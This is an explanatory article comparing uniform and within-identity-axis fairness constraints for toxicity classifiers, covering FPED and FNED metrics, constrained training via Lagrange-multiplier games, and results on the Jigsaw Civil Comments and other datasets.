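# Uniform and per-identity fairness constraints when reducing bias against several social identities

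## Identity groups, error rates and fairness constraints in toxicity detection

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads an online comment and estimates how likely people are to find it toxic. Websites use such programs to delete comments, hold them for a human moderator, or sort the moderator's queue. A fairness constraint is a condition that a developer adds to the classifier's training so that it makes mistakes at about the same rate on comments about different social groups. For a single identity such as gender, this means similar error rates for comments about women and comments about men. With gender, race and religion together, the developer must choose which groups to compare. Error rates for comments about Muslims could have to match those for comments about every other group, including men and white people, or only those for comments about Christians and Jews. Cheng, Ge and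 Liu (2022) argued for the narrower comparison in *Toward Understanding Bias Correlations for Mitigation in NLP*.

### Why classifiers flagged mentions of identity

The problem became known through classifiers built at Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) reports that toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic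 and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

Dixon and colleagues traced the fault to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, more than half of the comments containing "gay" must have been toxic. A classifier trained mostly on insulting uses of a word learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. The imbalance varied widely between words. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "black" was barely over-represented (0.7% of toxic comments against 0.6% overall).

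They also tested the explanation by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen because they contained the words most affected. This cut the spread in false alarms across identity terms by about 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it. This is decent evidence that the imbalance was a cause, though probably not the only one, since most of the spread remained.

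Newer systems still have some of this bias, but in a different form. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Jigsaw will shut down Perspective, the service that offers its classifiers, after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and large language models increasingly do this work. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four such models sentences that were identical except for the group named. Most of the differences in false alarms between groups shrank or disappeared; much of the apparent bias in the raw figures came from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes for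 only some groups. But two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. The test used short template sentences, which are easier to classify than real comments.

Detection performance still differs between identity groups on real or realistic text. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had GPT-5-mini label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. The model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, was 0.96 for texts about Christians and 0.76 for texts about Black people.

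### Groups and the two error rates

An identity axis is a social identity that distinguishes groups of people, such as gender, race or religion. A group is one value on an axis, such as women or Muslims. In toxicity research, a group consists of the comments that mention that value. A comment about Muslims may come from a Muslim, from someone attacking Muslims or from a reader correcting a newspaper. *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers usually know nothing about the writer and have to sort comments by content. Error rates by group therefore cannot show whether a classifier silences Black writers more than white ones, a separate problem tied partly to dialect.

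Suppose a classifier has judged 10,000 comments, of which 900 mention Christians and 1,000 mention Muslims, with no overlap. The counts are invented.

| Comments | Toxic, flagged | Toxic, missed | Non-toxic, flagged | Non-toxic, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention Christians | 60 | 40 | 40 | 760 |
| Mention Muslims | 150 | 50 | 120 | 680 |
| All 10,000 | 700 | 300 | 360 | 8,640 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-toxic comments that the classifier wrongly flags. It is 5% for comments about Christians (40 of 800) and 15% for comments about Muslims (120 of 800). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic comments that the classifier misses. It is 40% for comments about Christians (40 of 100) and 25% for comments about Muslims (50 of 200). The base rate is the share of comments about a group that are labeled toxic, which here is 11% for Christians (100 of 900)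 and 20% for Muslims (200 of 1,000).

In this example the classifier is harsher on comments about Muslims, flagging more of the harmless ones and letting fewer of the toxic ones through. A false positive in effect censors anyone who wants to discuss the group, while a false negative leaves the targets of abuse exposed to it. The harm also depends on how a website uses the classifier's output. Dixon and colleagues describe a site that reviews every comment before publishing it and uses the score to order the queue. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then be published sooner than others.

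Equalized odds, a criterion that Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed in 2016, requires the false positive and false negative rates to be the same for every group. Among comments with the same true label, the chance of being flagged should not depend on which group a comment mentions. As Baldini and colleagues note, the criterion still allows the classifier to flag a larger share of the comments about one group than about another. If 20% of the comments that mention one group are toxic and 11% of those that mention another are, an accurate classifier will flag a larger share of the first.

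Both rates depend on a chosen threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a comment. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. Models that answer only yes or no also differ widely in this trade-off. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared language models on the same moderation tasks and found that Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. A fairness comparison that uses only one of the two rates can therefore make a model look much better than it is.

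### FPED, FNED and the reference rate

Real classifiers do not meet equalized odds exactly, so Dixon and colleagues proposed the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED) to measure how far a classifier falls short.

FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_g|

FNED = Σ |FNR − FNR_g|

The sums run over the groups g. FPR_g and FNR_g are the error rates for group g, and FPR and FNR without the subscript are reference rates, which Dixon and colleagues computed over the whole test set. In the invented example, the reference FPR is 360 out of 9,000, or 4%. The FPR for comments about Christians differs from it by 1 percentage point and the FPR for comments about Muslims by 11, so FPED is 12 points. The reference FNR is 30%, and FNED is 10 + 5 = 15 points.

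If the reference is instead the FPR of the two religious groups pooled together, which is 160 out of 1,600, or 10%, FPED falls to 5 + 5 = 10 points, even though the classifier has made the same mistakes. Comments about Christians, which seemed to be treated almost perfectly when they were 1 point from the reference, are now as far from it as comments about Muslims. The choice of reference therefore affects both the size of FPED and which groups count as badly treated.

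Researchers have used different references when comparing identity groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compare each group with a "background" of all other data. Baldini and colleagues compare comments that mention any religion with comments that mention none. Cheng and colleagues use a separate reference for each identity axis.

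In the original work, Dixon and colleagues built a test set of 77,000 artificial comments by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___" and "I hate all ___". Every comment contained an identity term and every term appeared equally often, so the overall error rate was the average of the rates for the individual terms. Most comments in a real collection may mention none of the groups under study, in which case the overall error rate mainly reflects how the classifier handles other subjects.

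FPED and FNED are sums over groups, so they tend to grow as a researcher adds groups, and a total over seven groups is not directly comparable to a total over two. Both also weight every group equally, regardless of how many comments it has.

### Fairness constraints in general

FPED and FNED describe a finished classifier. A fairness constraint brings the same distances into the training. Ordinary training adjusts the model's internal weights, written θ, to minimise a loss, which is a number that grows as the predictions fit the labels worse. Gencoglu (2020), in *Cyberbullying Detection with Fairness Constraints*, added conditions to that search:

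minimise loss(θ), subject to |FPR − FPR_g| < τ_FPR and |FNR − FNR_g| < τ_FNR for every group g.

The two tolerances, τ, are the largest distances from the reference that the constraint allows. For the Jigsaw comments, Gencoglu set them at 3 percentage points for the FPR and 2 for the FNR. N groups give 2N conditions, and enforcing them requires extra techniques because error rates are calculated from counts and therefore change in steps.

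Under this formula, two groups that both satisfy the constraint can still differ from each other by almost twice the tolerance, or nearly 6 points of FPR in Gencoglu's setting. FPED cannot exceed N times the tolerance. A group can also violate the constraint because its FPR is too low. In the invented table, with a reference of 4% and a tolerance of 3 points, comments about Christians satisfy the constraint at 5%, while comments about Muslims are far outside it at 15%. With the pooled reference of 10%, comments about Christians violate it too, because their FPR is more than 3 points below the reference.

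The constraint does not require the classifier to be accurate. A classifier that flags nothing satisfies every condition perfectly, because its FPR is 0% and its FNR is 100% for every group, and only the loss penalizes it for missing all the toxic text.

A uniform constraint holds all groups on all axes to one reference rate, while a within-axis constraint holds each group only to the rate of its own axis. The optimisation problem has the same form in both cases, and the developer can choose to use the same tolerances.

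### The Jigsaw comments

Cheng and colleagues tested their proposal on reader comments posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The sites used a commenting plug-in called Civil Comments, whose makers released the archive when they shut down. Jigsaw then paid for labels. Borkan and colleagues describe how crowd workers rated about 1.8 million comments for toxicity and, for some 450,000 of them, also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by picking from a list. This catches references, such as "same-sex marriage", that a search for identity words would miss. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each published label is the fraction of annotators who applied it, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off before a comment counts as toxic or as belonging to a group. Annotators who rated a reply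 did not see the comment it answered.

The 2022 study used 403,957 comments with both kinds of label. Gencoglu had used the same number for gender alone.

| Axis | Group | Share of all comments | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Gender | Female | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Race | Black | 3.7% | 31.4% |
| Race | White | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Religion | Christian | 10.0% | 9.1% |
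| Religion | Jewish | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Religion | Muslim | 5.2% | 22.8% |
| | Overall | 38.1% | 11.4% |

Comments about either race are toxic about twice as often as comments about either gender. The base rates differ by only 1.3 points between the two genders and 3.3 points between the two races. But comments about Muslims are toxic two and a half times as often as comments about Christians. This 13.7-point gap is nearly as wide as the one between the gender groups and the racial groups.

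The seven shares add up to 51.2%, while the overall share is 38.1%, so many comments must belong to more than one group. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a non-toxic comment about which voters Hillary Clinton could win. It mentions men, women and "the blacks and Hispanics", so it counts under both gender and race. If a classifier wrongly flags such a comment, that one mistake raises the FPR of several groups on two axes. Groups on the same axis often overlap too. In the Jigsaw data that Baldini and colleagues used for testing, 40% of the comments about men were also about women.

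The base rates may not represent news comments in general. Borkan and colleagues explain that a model preselected some of the comments sent for identity labelling so that crowd workers would often see identity content. In the full set of 1.8 million comments, 8.0% are toxic, compared with 11.4% in the subset labelled for identity.

Some groups are also small once the data is split. Cheng and colleagues kept 15% of the comments, about 60,600, for testing. Based on the shares in the table, roughly 1,150 of those mention Jews, and fewer than 200 of that group are toxic, so each additional missed toxic comment raises the group's FNR by about half a percentage point.

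Besides the seven groups in the study, the crowd workers' list had Latino, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and transgender options, as well as two axes that Cheng and colleagues left out entirely, disability and sexual orientation. The study therefore does not include gay people, the original example of the problem, among the groups it compares, although Borkan and colleagues put the base rate for comments about them at 28.4%, about the same as for comments about white people.

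## The case for one error-rate standard across all identities

On the uniform view, someone who writes a harmless comment about black people has the same claim to see it published as someone who writes a harmless comment about women. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) applies this principle to moderation by saying that a classifier should not be more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another. Dixon and colleagues similarly defined bias as better performance on comments about some groups than about others. Their definition does not limit the comparison to groups on the same axis, and their original FPED used one overall rate for every identity term.

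Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments about black people and 20% of those about white people, but only 5% of those about women and 5% of those about men. It satisfies a within-axis constraint because its error rates are equal within race and within gender. Yet a harmless comment about race is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one about gender, and equal error rates between the races do little to help the person who wrote it.

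Real classifiers can show this pattern. For *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Compared with comments that mention no identity, the model's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments about white people, 16.7 higher for black people, 5.1 higher for men and 3.6 higher for women. The two racial groups differ by about 3 points and the two genders by less than 2, but each racial group differs from either gender by more than 11.

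Those figures mix false alarms with misses. A second measure in the same study better isolates errors on harmless comments. It pairs a harmless comment about a group with a toxic comment that mentions no identity, and counts how often the classifier wrongly gives the harmless one the higher toxicity score. This happened in about 22% of pairs for white people and 24% for black people, against 12% for women and 14% for men. The test set held only 276 comments about white people and 146 about black people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between race and gender is large.

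Some extra false alarms on comments about race might be expected if those comments are toxic more often, but a difference in base rates cannot explain why the models that Wang and Song tested missed more of the hate against women. Their test sentences were identical except for the group named, so all seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants) had the same base rate. One model, Hy4 Preview, did not classify "I really can't stand women like you" as hateful, but did when the sentence named any of the other groups. It missed the version about women in 30 templates. In 22 of these, its explanation for that version described the sentence as a personal matter or as not targeting a group, while its explanation for at least one other version cited the group's protected status. A definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic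 did not close the gap. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts, but the verdicts differ either way. A rule that compares error rates for women only with those for men could miss this fault entirely, since a model that was equally lenient about "men like you" would pass.

Simplicity also favors a single standard. A TensorFlow tutorial aims to keep the false positive rate at or below 2% for comments on each of sexuality, gender identity, religion and race, though its code applies the limit only to sexuality. Anyone with labelled comments can check a limit like that. Nobody has to decide whether Jews belong with the religions or with the ethnic groups, and a developer cannot hide a gap by grouping the identities differently. Developers must still choose the reference rate or ceiling.

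### How constrained training works

The standard is of practical use only if developers can train a classifier to meet it. Gencoglu began with the 2N conditions described earlier, which would mean 14 for the seven Jigsaw groups. Training becomes less likely to settle on a solution as conditions accumulate, so Gencoglu replaced them with four:

max(FPR_1, …, FPR_N) − FPR < τ_FPR

FPR − min(FPR_1, …, FPR_N) < τ_FPR

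max(FNR_1, …, FNR_N) − FNR < τ_FNR

FNR − min(FNR_1, …, FNR_N) < τ_FNR

Limiting only the highest and lowest error rates is as strict as limiting every group's rate, because if those two are within the tolerance, all the rates between them are too. The number of conditions stays at four regardless of the number of groups. But at any moment the conditions act only on the groups with the most extreme rates, and they shift to other groups when the extremes change.

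The harder problem is that gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can't reduce an error rate directly. It calculates how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but an error rate hardly ever responds to a tiny change. In the invented example from the previous section, the classifier wrongly flags 120 of 800 harmless comments about Muslims, an FPR of 15%. A small adjustment to the weights may lower all 120 scores slightly, but the FPR stays at 15% unless at least one score crosses the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist at the points where a score crosses the threshold, because the rate jumps there.

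Gencoglu's solution came from Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. They start from a standard technique, Lagrange multipliers, which turns each constraint into a price. Write g_i(θ) for the amount by which the classifier exceeds constraint i, so that a negative value means the constraint holds. The combined objective is

L(θ, λ) = loss(θ) + Σ λ_i g_i(θ), with every λ_i ≥ 0.

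Training adjusts the weights θ to make L smaller and the multipliers λ to make it larger. While the classifier violates a constraint, g_i is positive and the constraint's multiplier rises, which keeps increasing the penalty for the violation. Once the constraint holds, the multiplier falls again. Mathematicians describe this as a game between two players, one choosing θ and the other choosing λ.

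When the problem is convex (bowl-shaped), the two players settle at the best solution that satisfies the constraints. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the players may have no point at which to settle. Cotter and colleagues illustrate this with a small problem on a rectangle. Whatever the multipliers are, the θ-player's best move is one of the four corners, and every corner violates a constraint. The multipliers then change, the θ-player moves to another corner, and the process repeats.

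Their remedy for the missing gradient is a proxy constraint, a smooth stand-in that is never smaller than the real one. A proxy for the FPR might add a penalty that grows with the score of each harmless comment, so that lowering a score always helps a little. The obvious approach would be to use the proxy throughout, but the training would then enforce the proxy and not the actual error rate. Cotter and colleagues noticed that only the θ-player needs gradients. The λ-player only has to know how large the violation is, and a program can find that out by counting errors. So each player gets its own objective:

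θ-player minimises: λ_1 loss(θ) + Σ λ_(i+1) g̃_i(θ)

λ-player maximises: Σ λ_(i+1) g_i(θ)

g̃_i is the proxy for g_i, and the multipliers are non-negative and add up to 1. Weight shifts from the ordinary loss to a constraint's proxy when the real error rates violate that constraint, and shifts back to the loss when all the constraints hold by a margin. Gencoglu describes the game as zero-sum, but Cotter and colleagues call it non-zero-sum because the players optimise different quantities.

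Their own experiment, which applied a uniform constraint across race and sex, shows why the distinction between proxy and real constraint matters. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For women, men, black people and white people alike, it had to recognise high earners at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, it reached only 81.6% of that rate for black people and 89.5% for women, with an error rate of 14.2%. When both players used the proxy, the model overshot, recognising black high earners at 126% of the overall rate, and the error rate rose to 16.3%. When the λ-player used the real constraint, the model narrowly missed the target on new data, reaching 94.9% for black people and 94.1% for women. Its error rate was 14.4%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than without constraints.

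The theoretical guarantee applies to a random mixture of models, which needs at most one more model than there are constraints. With Gencoglu's four constraints, that would mean up to five networks, with one drawn at random for each comment. Gencoglu instead kept a single network from each run, the one with the highest F1 score on a validation set. The guarantee does not cover a network chosen this way, and the F1 score does not take into account whether the constraints hold.

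Error rates for small groups are also hard to estimate during training, which works through the data in small batches, 128 comments at a time in both Gencoglu's study and the TensorFlow tutorial. Only 1.3% of the tutorial's comments concern sexuality, so a random batch contains one or two of them. The tutorial therefore draws a second stream of batches entirely from comments that mention the protected topics, and uses it only for the constraints. Gencoglu also used two streams, one for the ordinary loss and one to track violations. The classifier needs group labels only during training.

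### Gencoglu's four experiments

Gencoglu used a multilingual language model to turn each post into a list of numbers, then trained a small three-layer network on those lists, once with constraints and once without. Total bias in the table is FPED plus FNED on the test set. Recall is the share of toxic or hateful posts that the classifier correctly flags, or 1 − FNR.

| Data | Groups | Tolerance in points (FNR / FPR) | Total bias | Reduction | F1 | Recall |
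|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, 403,957 comments | Male, female | 2 / 3 | 0.147 → 0.031 | 78.7% | 0.51 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.49 |
| Twitter, 107,441 tweets | Five languages | 15 / 10 | 1.781 → 1.579 | 11.3% | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.70 |
| Wikipedia, 77,972 comments | Posted 2001–2014, 2015–2016 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.018 → 0.001 | 94.9% | 0.77 → 0.84 | 0.82 → 0.78 |
| Gab, 27,665 posts | Religion, race, nationality | 10 / 15 | 1.203 → 0.872 | 27.5% | 0.45 → 0.47 | 0.65 → 0.48 |

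The constraints reduced both bias and recall in all four of Gencoglu's experiments. On the Jigsaw comments, the share of toxic comments that the classifier missed rose from a quarter to half. Gencoglu still concludes that the constraints reduce bias without harming the classifier, because F1 never fell.

The Jigsaw result looks less impressive given how much the overall false positive rate (FPR) also fell. The published precision and recall, together with the 11.4% base rate, imply that it dropped by roughly 70%, from about 15% to about 4%. FPED fell by 73%, from 0.116 to 0.031, so the differences between the groups barely changed relative to the overall rate. Gencoglu noticed that the constraints tended to lower the FPR at the expense of the false negative rate, and pointed out that rates have less room to differ as they approach zero. Without a comparison to an unconstrained classifier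 with a higher threshold that flagged equally few comments, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the constraints and how much from flagging less.

The experiment on Gab, a social network, is the most relevant to the uniform view because it is the only one of the four that compares several identity axes. The posts are labeled for hate speech, and Gencoglu held those about religion, race and nationality to one overall error rate. The test is only partial because each axis counts as one group, so a classifier could treat posts about Muslims much worse than posts about Christians and still satisfy the constraint.

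Almost all of the improvement on Gab came from false positives. FPED fell from 0.968 to 0.644, while FNED barely changed, from 0.236 to 0.228. On Twitter, FNED rose slightly, from 1.293 to 1.316. The Gab result was also well short of the target. If all three groups had stayed within the 15-point tolerance, FPED would have been at most 0.45, so at least one group must have exceeded it. Gencoglu reports that several groups did in the Gab and Twitter experiments.

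The constraint affected the three axes differently. Gencoglu scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well predictions match the true labels, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement. The score rose from 0.240 to 0.279 for religion and from 0.198 to 0.225 for race, but fell from 0.473 to 0.412 for nationality. Nationality had been by far the easiest to classify, so the constraint narrowed the differences partly by lowering the highest score. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the test set contained only about 200 posts about nationality and Gencoglu reports a single split of the data.

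The four reductions are not comparable enough to show, for instance, that constraints work better for gender than for race and religion. The experiments differ in their data, in the number of groups (two, three or five) and in their tolerances, which range from half a point to 15 points. They also start from very different levels of bias. The 94.9% reduction on Wikipedia removed less than 2 points of total bias, whereas the 27.5% reduction on Gab removed 33 points and the 11.3% reduction on Twitter removed 20. Gencoglu's suspicion that two groups are easier to equalise than five is plausible, but these experiments cannot test it because the data, tolerances and starting bias also varied.

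Gencoglu also warned against making the constraints too strict. With very small tolerances, or several notions of fairness at once, training may oscillate or settle on a trivial solution, such as flagging nothing. Each experiment used one tolerance for all its groups. Gencoglu thought separate tolerances might produce fairer models, though the developer would then have more settings to tune.

Constraints that hold in training may also fail on new comments. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *OxonFair* that large networks often fit their training data perfectly. Every group then has an error rate of zero, so any constraint on the differences between groups is met automatically. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained under a fairness constraint had no gap between groups on the training data but a gap of 8.8 points on the test data. They instead leave the trained model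 unchanged and choose a separate threshold for each group, using comments held back from training. On Jigsaw comments, this method reduced the gap in recall between religious groups from 7.3 to 3.8 points and raised F1 slightly.

That method would be hard to extend to a uniform standard, however. It assigns each comment to a single group, but many Jigsaw comments mention several. The search also grows exponentially with the number of groups. In a timing test on census data, it took under a second for four groups and 43 seconds for five. Delaney and colleagues ran their toxicity tests on one axis at a time.

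### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still routinely measure bias against a uniform standard. Wang and Song compare each group with the other six, regardless of axis, and Surana compares every group with the same background. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, score stereotyping in large language models by summing FPED and FNED, as Gencoglu did. However, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, use the same seven groups as Cheng and colleagues but compare each one only with the average for its own axis.

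Uniform constraints during training are much rarer, and none of these four studies uses them. Feng and colleagues train their models on pairs of biased and unbiased reasoning and use FPED and FNED only for evaluation. Surana tried two other methods that cover all the groups at once, one that gives more weight to comments from small groups and one that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Neither closed the gap between race and the other axes. The excess error rate for comments about white people rose from 19.9 points to 21.7 with the first method and 20.5 with the second, while the much smaller excess for Christians fell from 3.8 points to 1.7 and 1.2. These methods do not target error rates directly, so a constraint might do better, but the results suggest that the largest gaps are also the hardest to close.

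Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that there is still no standard, widely accepted way to train deep networks under constraints. Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-CoLe*, trained a model to predict whether defendants would reoffend. They limited how far a prediction may shift when a defendant's race or gender changes, and used the same limit for both. This is a uniform constraint, though not one on error rates. Training with ordinary Lagrange multipliers still oscillated, as Gencoglu had warned it could. An augmented version, which adds a penalty term to the objective, was steadier and satisfied the constraints better.

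## The case for comparing groups only within the same identity

Cheng and colleagues kept almost all of Gencoglu's method, including the data, the three-layer network and the tolerances, but changed the rate that each group has to match. Uniform constraints would force a classifier to have similar error rates on comments about men and comments about black people. Cheng and colleagues expected this to produce "sub-optimal solutions", because each identity has its own distribution of bias and its own language. For example, they say gender-related swear words are more common in comments biased against a gender than in comments biased against a religion. They therefore compare men only with women, black people only with white people, and Christians, Jews and Muslims only with one another.

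The example gives the argument only weak support. Gendered insults are to be expected in gendered abuse, and a difference in vocabulary matters here only if it makes toxic comments easier to recognise on one axis than on another. That could well happen, since a classifier can probably spot slurs more easily than insinuation. A uniform rule would then require the classifier to perform equally well on every axis, even though toxic comments are harder to recognise on some.

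Comments on some axes seem harder to classify. Surana measured how often the model gave a toxic comment about a group a higher score than a harmless comment about the same group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.91 for men and 0.90 for women, but 0.76 for both black and white people. For Christians, Jews and Muslims it was 0.93, 0.89 and 0.87. The two bias-reduction methods Surana tried barely changed these results. The results come from one small model and do not show that vocabulary is the reason for the differences, but they fit the claim that gender and race pose different problems to a classifier.

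When toxicity is harder to detect for some identities than for others, equalising error rates across them can make a classifier worse for the easier ones. Varying the decision threshold for a group traces a curve of the pairs of error rates that the classifier can reach for that group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that adjusting a finished classifier can equalise both error rates only at a point within reach for every group. Suppose that at a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% a classifier misses 20% of toxic comments about gender and 50% of those about race. To equalise both rates at that FPR, it would have to miss half of the toxic comments about gender too, by randomly letting through abuse that it had correctly detected. A within-axis rule avoids this because it doesn't require error rates for gender to match those for race.

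But Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in the same pressure. Under their criterion, poor accuracy on one group lowers accuracy for every group, which gives the developer a reason to collect better data. A within-axis rule removes that incentive when a classifier does equally badly on every group on an axis, as Surana's did on both racial groups.

### One change to the constraints

Write FPR_a and FNR_a for the error rates over all comments that mention any group on axis a. Gencoglu required |FPR − FPR_g| < τ_FPR for each group g, where FPR is the overall rate. Cheng and colleagues require, for every axis a and every group g on that axis:

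|FPR_a − FPR_g| < τ_FPR

|FNR_a − FNR_g| < τ_FNR

Only the subscript a in the reference rate changes. Seven groups still give 14 conditions, and the tolerances on every axis remain 3 percentage points for the FPR and 2 for the FNR.

The change matters even to a developer concerned only with race. A classifier that is equally harsh on comments about black people and white people can violate Gencoglu's rule, but it has no racial bias under the within-axis rule.

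Cheng and colleagues changed the measure of bias in the same way:

FPED_J = Σ_a Σ_(g on a) |FPR_a − FPR_g|

FNED_J = Σ_a Σ_(g on a) |FNR_a − FNR_g|

The joint bias metric is FPED_J plus FNED_J, where J stands for "joint". When an axis has two groups that do not overlap, the axis rate lies between the two group rates, so the two distances in the inner sum add up to the gap between the groups. Gender therefore contributes the difference between the FPRs for men and women to FPED_J, however many comments each group has. This simplification does not apply to religion, which has three groups.

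FPED_J can be above zero even when the classifier treats men and women identically, because some comments are about both. Suppose 100 harmless comments are about men, 100 are about women, and 40 of these are about both. The classifier wrongly flags 20% of the shared comments and 5% of the others. The FPR is then 11% for each group but only 8.75% for the axis (14 of 160), because the pooled count includes each shared comment once. The two gaps of 2.25 points add up to an FPED_J of 4.5 points.

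Researchers handle overlap in different ways. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which also analysed the Civil Comments data, dropped every comment that mentioned more than one identity in a category, partly to avoid double counting. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of machine-learning benchmarks, keeps the overlapping groups and scores each model by its worst result across eight groups, which needs no reference rate. Comparing the groups on an axis directly with each other would also solve the problem and match how Cheng and colleagues describe their aim in words.

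Measuring bias one identity at a time was already common before 2022. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, reviewed 146 papers and argued that the right reference depends on the question. To learn whether a model does worse on a group than in general, a researcher should compare the group with all the data. To learn whether it treats disadvantaged groups differently from a privileged one, the researcher should compare them with the privileged group. In their experiments, they analysed each identity separately. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) likewise leaves the reference group for the researcher to specify, and reports that there is still no consensus on how to judge fairness for several groups jointly. Cheng and colleagues extended the within-identity comparison to training a classifier for several identities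 at once.

Czarnowska and colleagues also recommended dividing FPED and FNED by the number of groups, which the joint metric does not do. Religion contributes three terms to the metric while gender and race contribute two each, so religion tends to count for more.

### An example with four groups

In this invented example, each of four groups is mentioned in 1,000 harmless comments, and no comment mentions more than one group. Another 8,000 harmless comments mention none, and the classifier wrongly flags 7% of those. Its overall FPR is 10% (1,200 of 12,000).

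| Group | FPR | Distance from overall rate (10%) | Axis rate | Distance from axis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8% | 2 points | 9% | 1 point |
| Women | 10% | 0 points | 9% | 1 point |
| Black | 24% | 14 points | 23% | 1 point |
| White | 22% | 12 points | 23% | 1 point |
| FPED | | 28 points | | 4 points |

For the same classifier, FPED is 28 points when measured against the overall rate and 4 points when measured against the axis rates. With a tolerance of 3 points, the classifier fails the uniform rule because of both racial groups but easily passes the within-axis rule. It is still 14 points more likely, on average, to flag a harmless comment about race than one about gender. Whether that gap is an injustice or just a difference between topics is a moral question.

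A drop in reported bias therefore means little if the researcher changed the reference rate at the same time. Here the change alone removes 86% of FPED. It would remove as much if the uniform reference were the average of the four groups, 16%, because the distances from it would be 8, 6, 8 and 6 points, which again add up to 28. With that reference, men and women would also violate the constraint because they have too few false alarms.

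If nothing else changed, the developer would have to cut the FPR for the two racial groups to about 11% to satisfy the uniform rule in this example, but not to satisfy the within-axis rule. The cut would prevent about 240 harmless comments about race from being flagged.

### Which rule is looser

The within-axis rule is looser than the uniform one in the sense that a uniform tolerance of τ implies a within-axis tolerance of 2τ. If every group's FPR is within τ of the overall rate, any two groups on an axis differ by at most 2τ. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (Jiang and Dobriban, 2025) uses a more general form of this relation, in which all pairs of groups are within δ of each other exactly when some common centre lies within δ/2 of every group. If the groups on an axis do not overlap, the axis rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it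 lies between the lowest and the highest of them. No group can therefore be more than 2τ from its axis rate. The same proof works for the FNR.

A classifier that satisfies the within-axis rule may still fail the uniform rule at any useful tolerance. For example, a classifier that flagged every harmless comment about race and none about gender would perfectly satisfy the within-axis rule for the false positive rate.

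The doubling matters because Cheng and colleagues did not double the tolerance. If a group makes up a share w of the harmless comments on its axis, the uniform rule guarantees only that the group is within 2τ(1 − w) of the axis rate. For two groups of equal size, w is one half and the bound is τ, so the within-axis rule is looser than the uniform rule even at the same tolerance. The gender groups in the Jigsaw data are close to equal in size. But only about 11% of the harmless comments about religion mention Jews (ignoring overlap), so their bound is nearly 1.8τ.

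A classifier can satisfy the uniform rule and fail the within-axis rule at the same tolerance. Suppose the overall FPR is 10%, with 12.5% for Christians and Muslims and 7.5% for Jews. Each group's rate is 2.5 points from the overall rate, within a 3-point tolerance. But with the Jigsaw group sizes, the rate for religion as a whole is about 12%, and the rate for Jews is about 4.5 points below that. The within-axis rule allows larger differences between axes, but it can be stricter than the uniform rule about a small group whose rate differs from that of a large group on the same axis.

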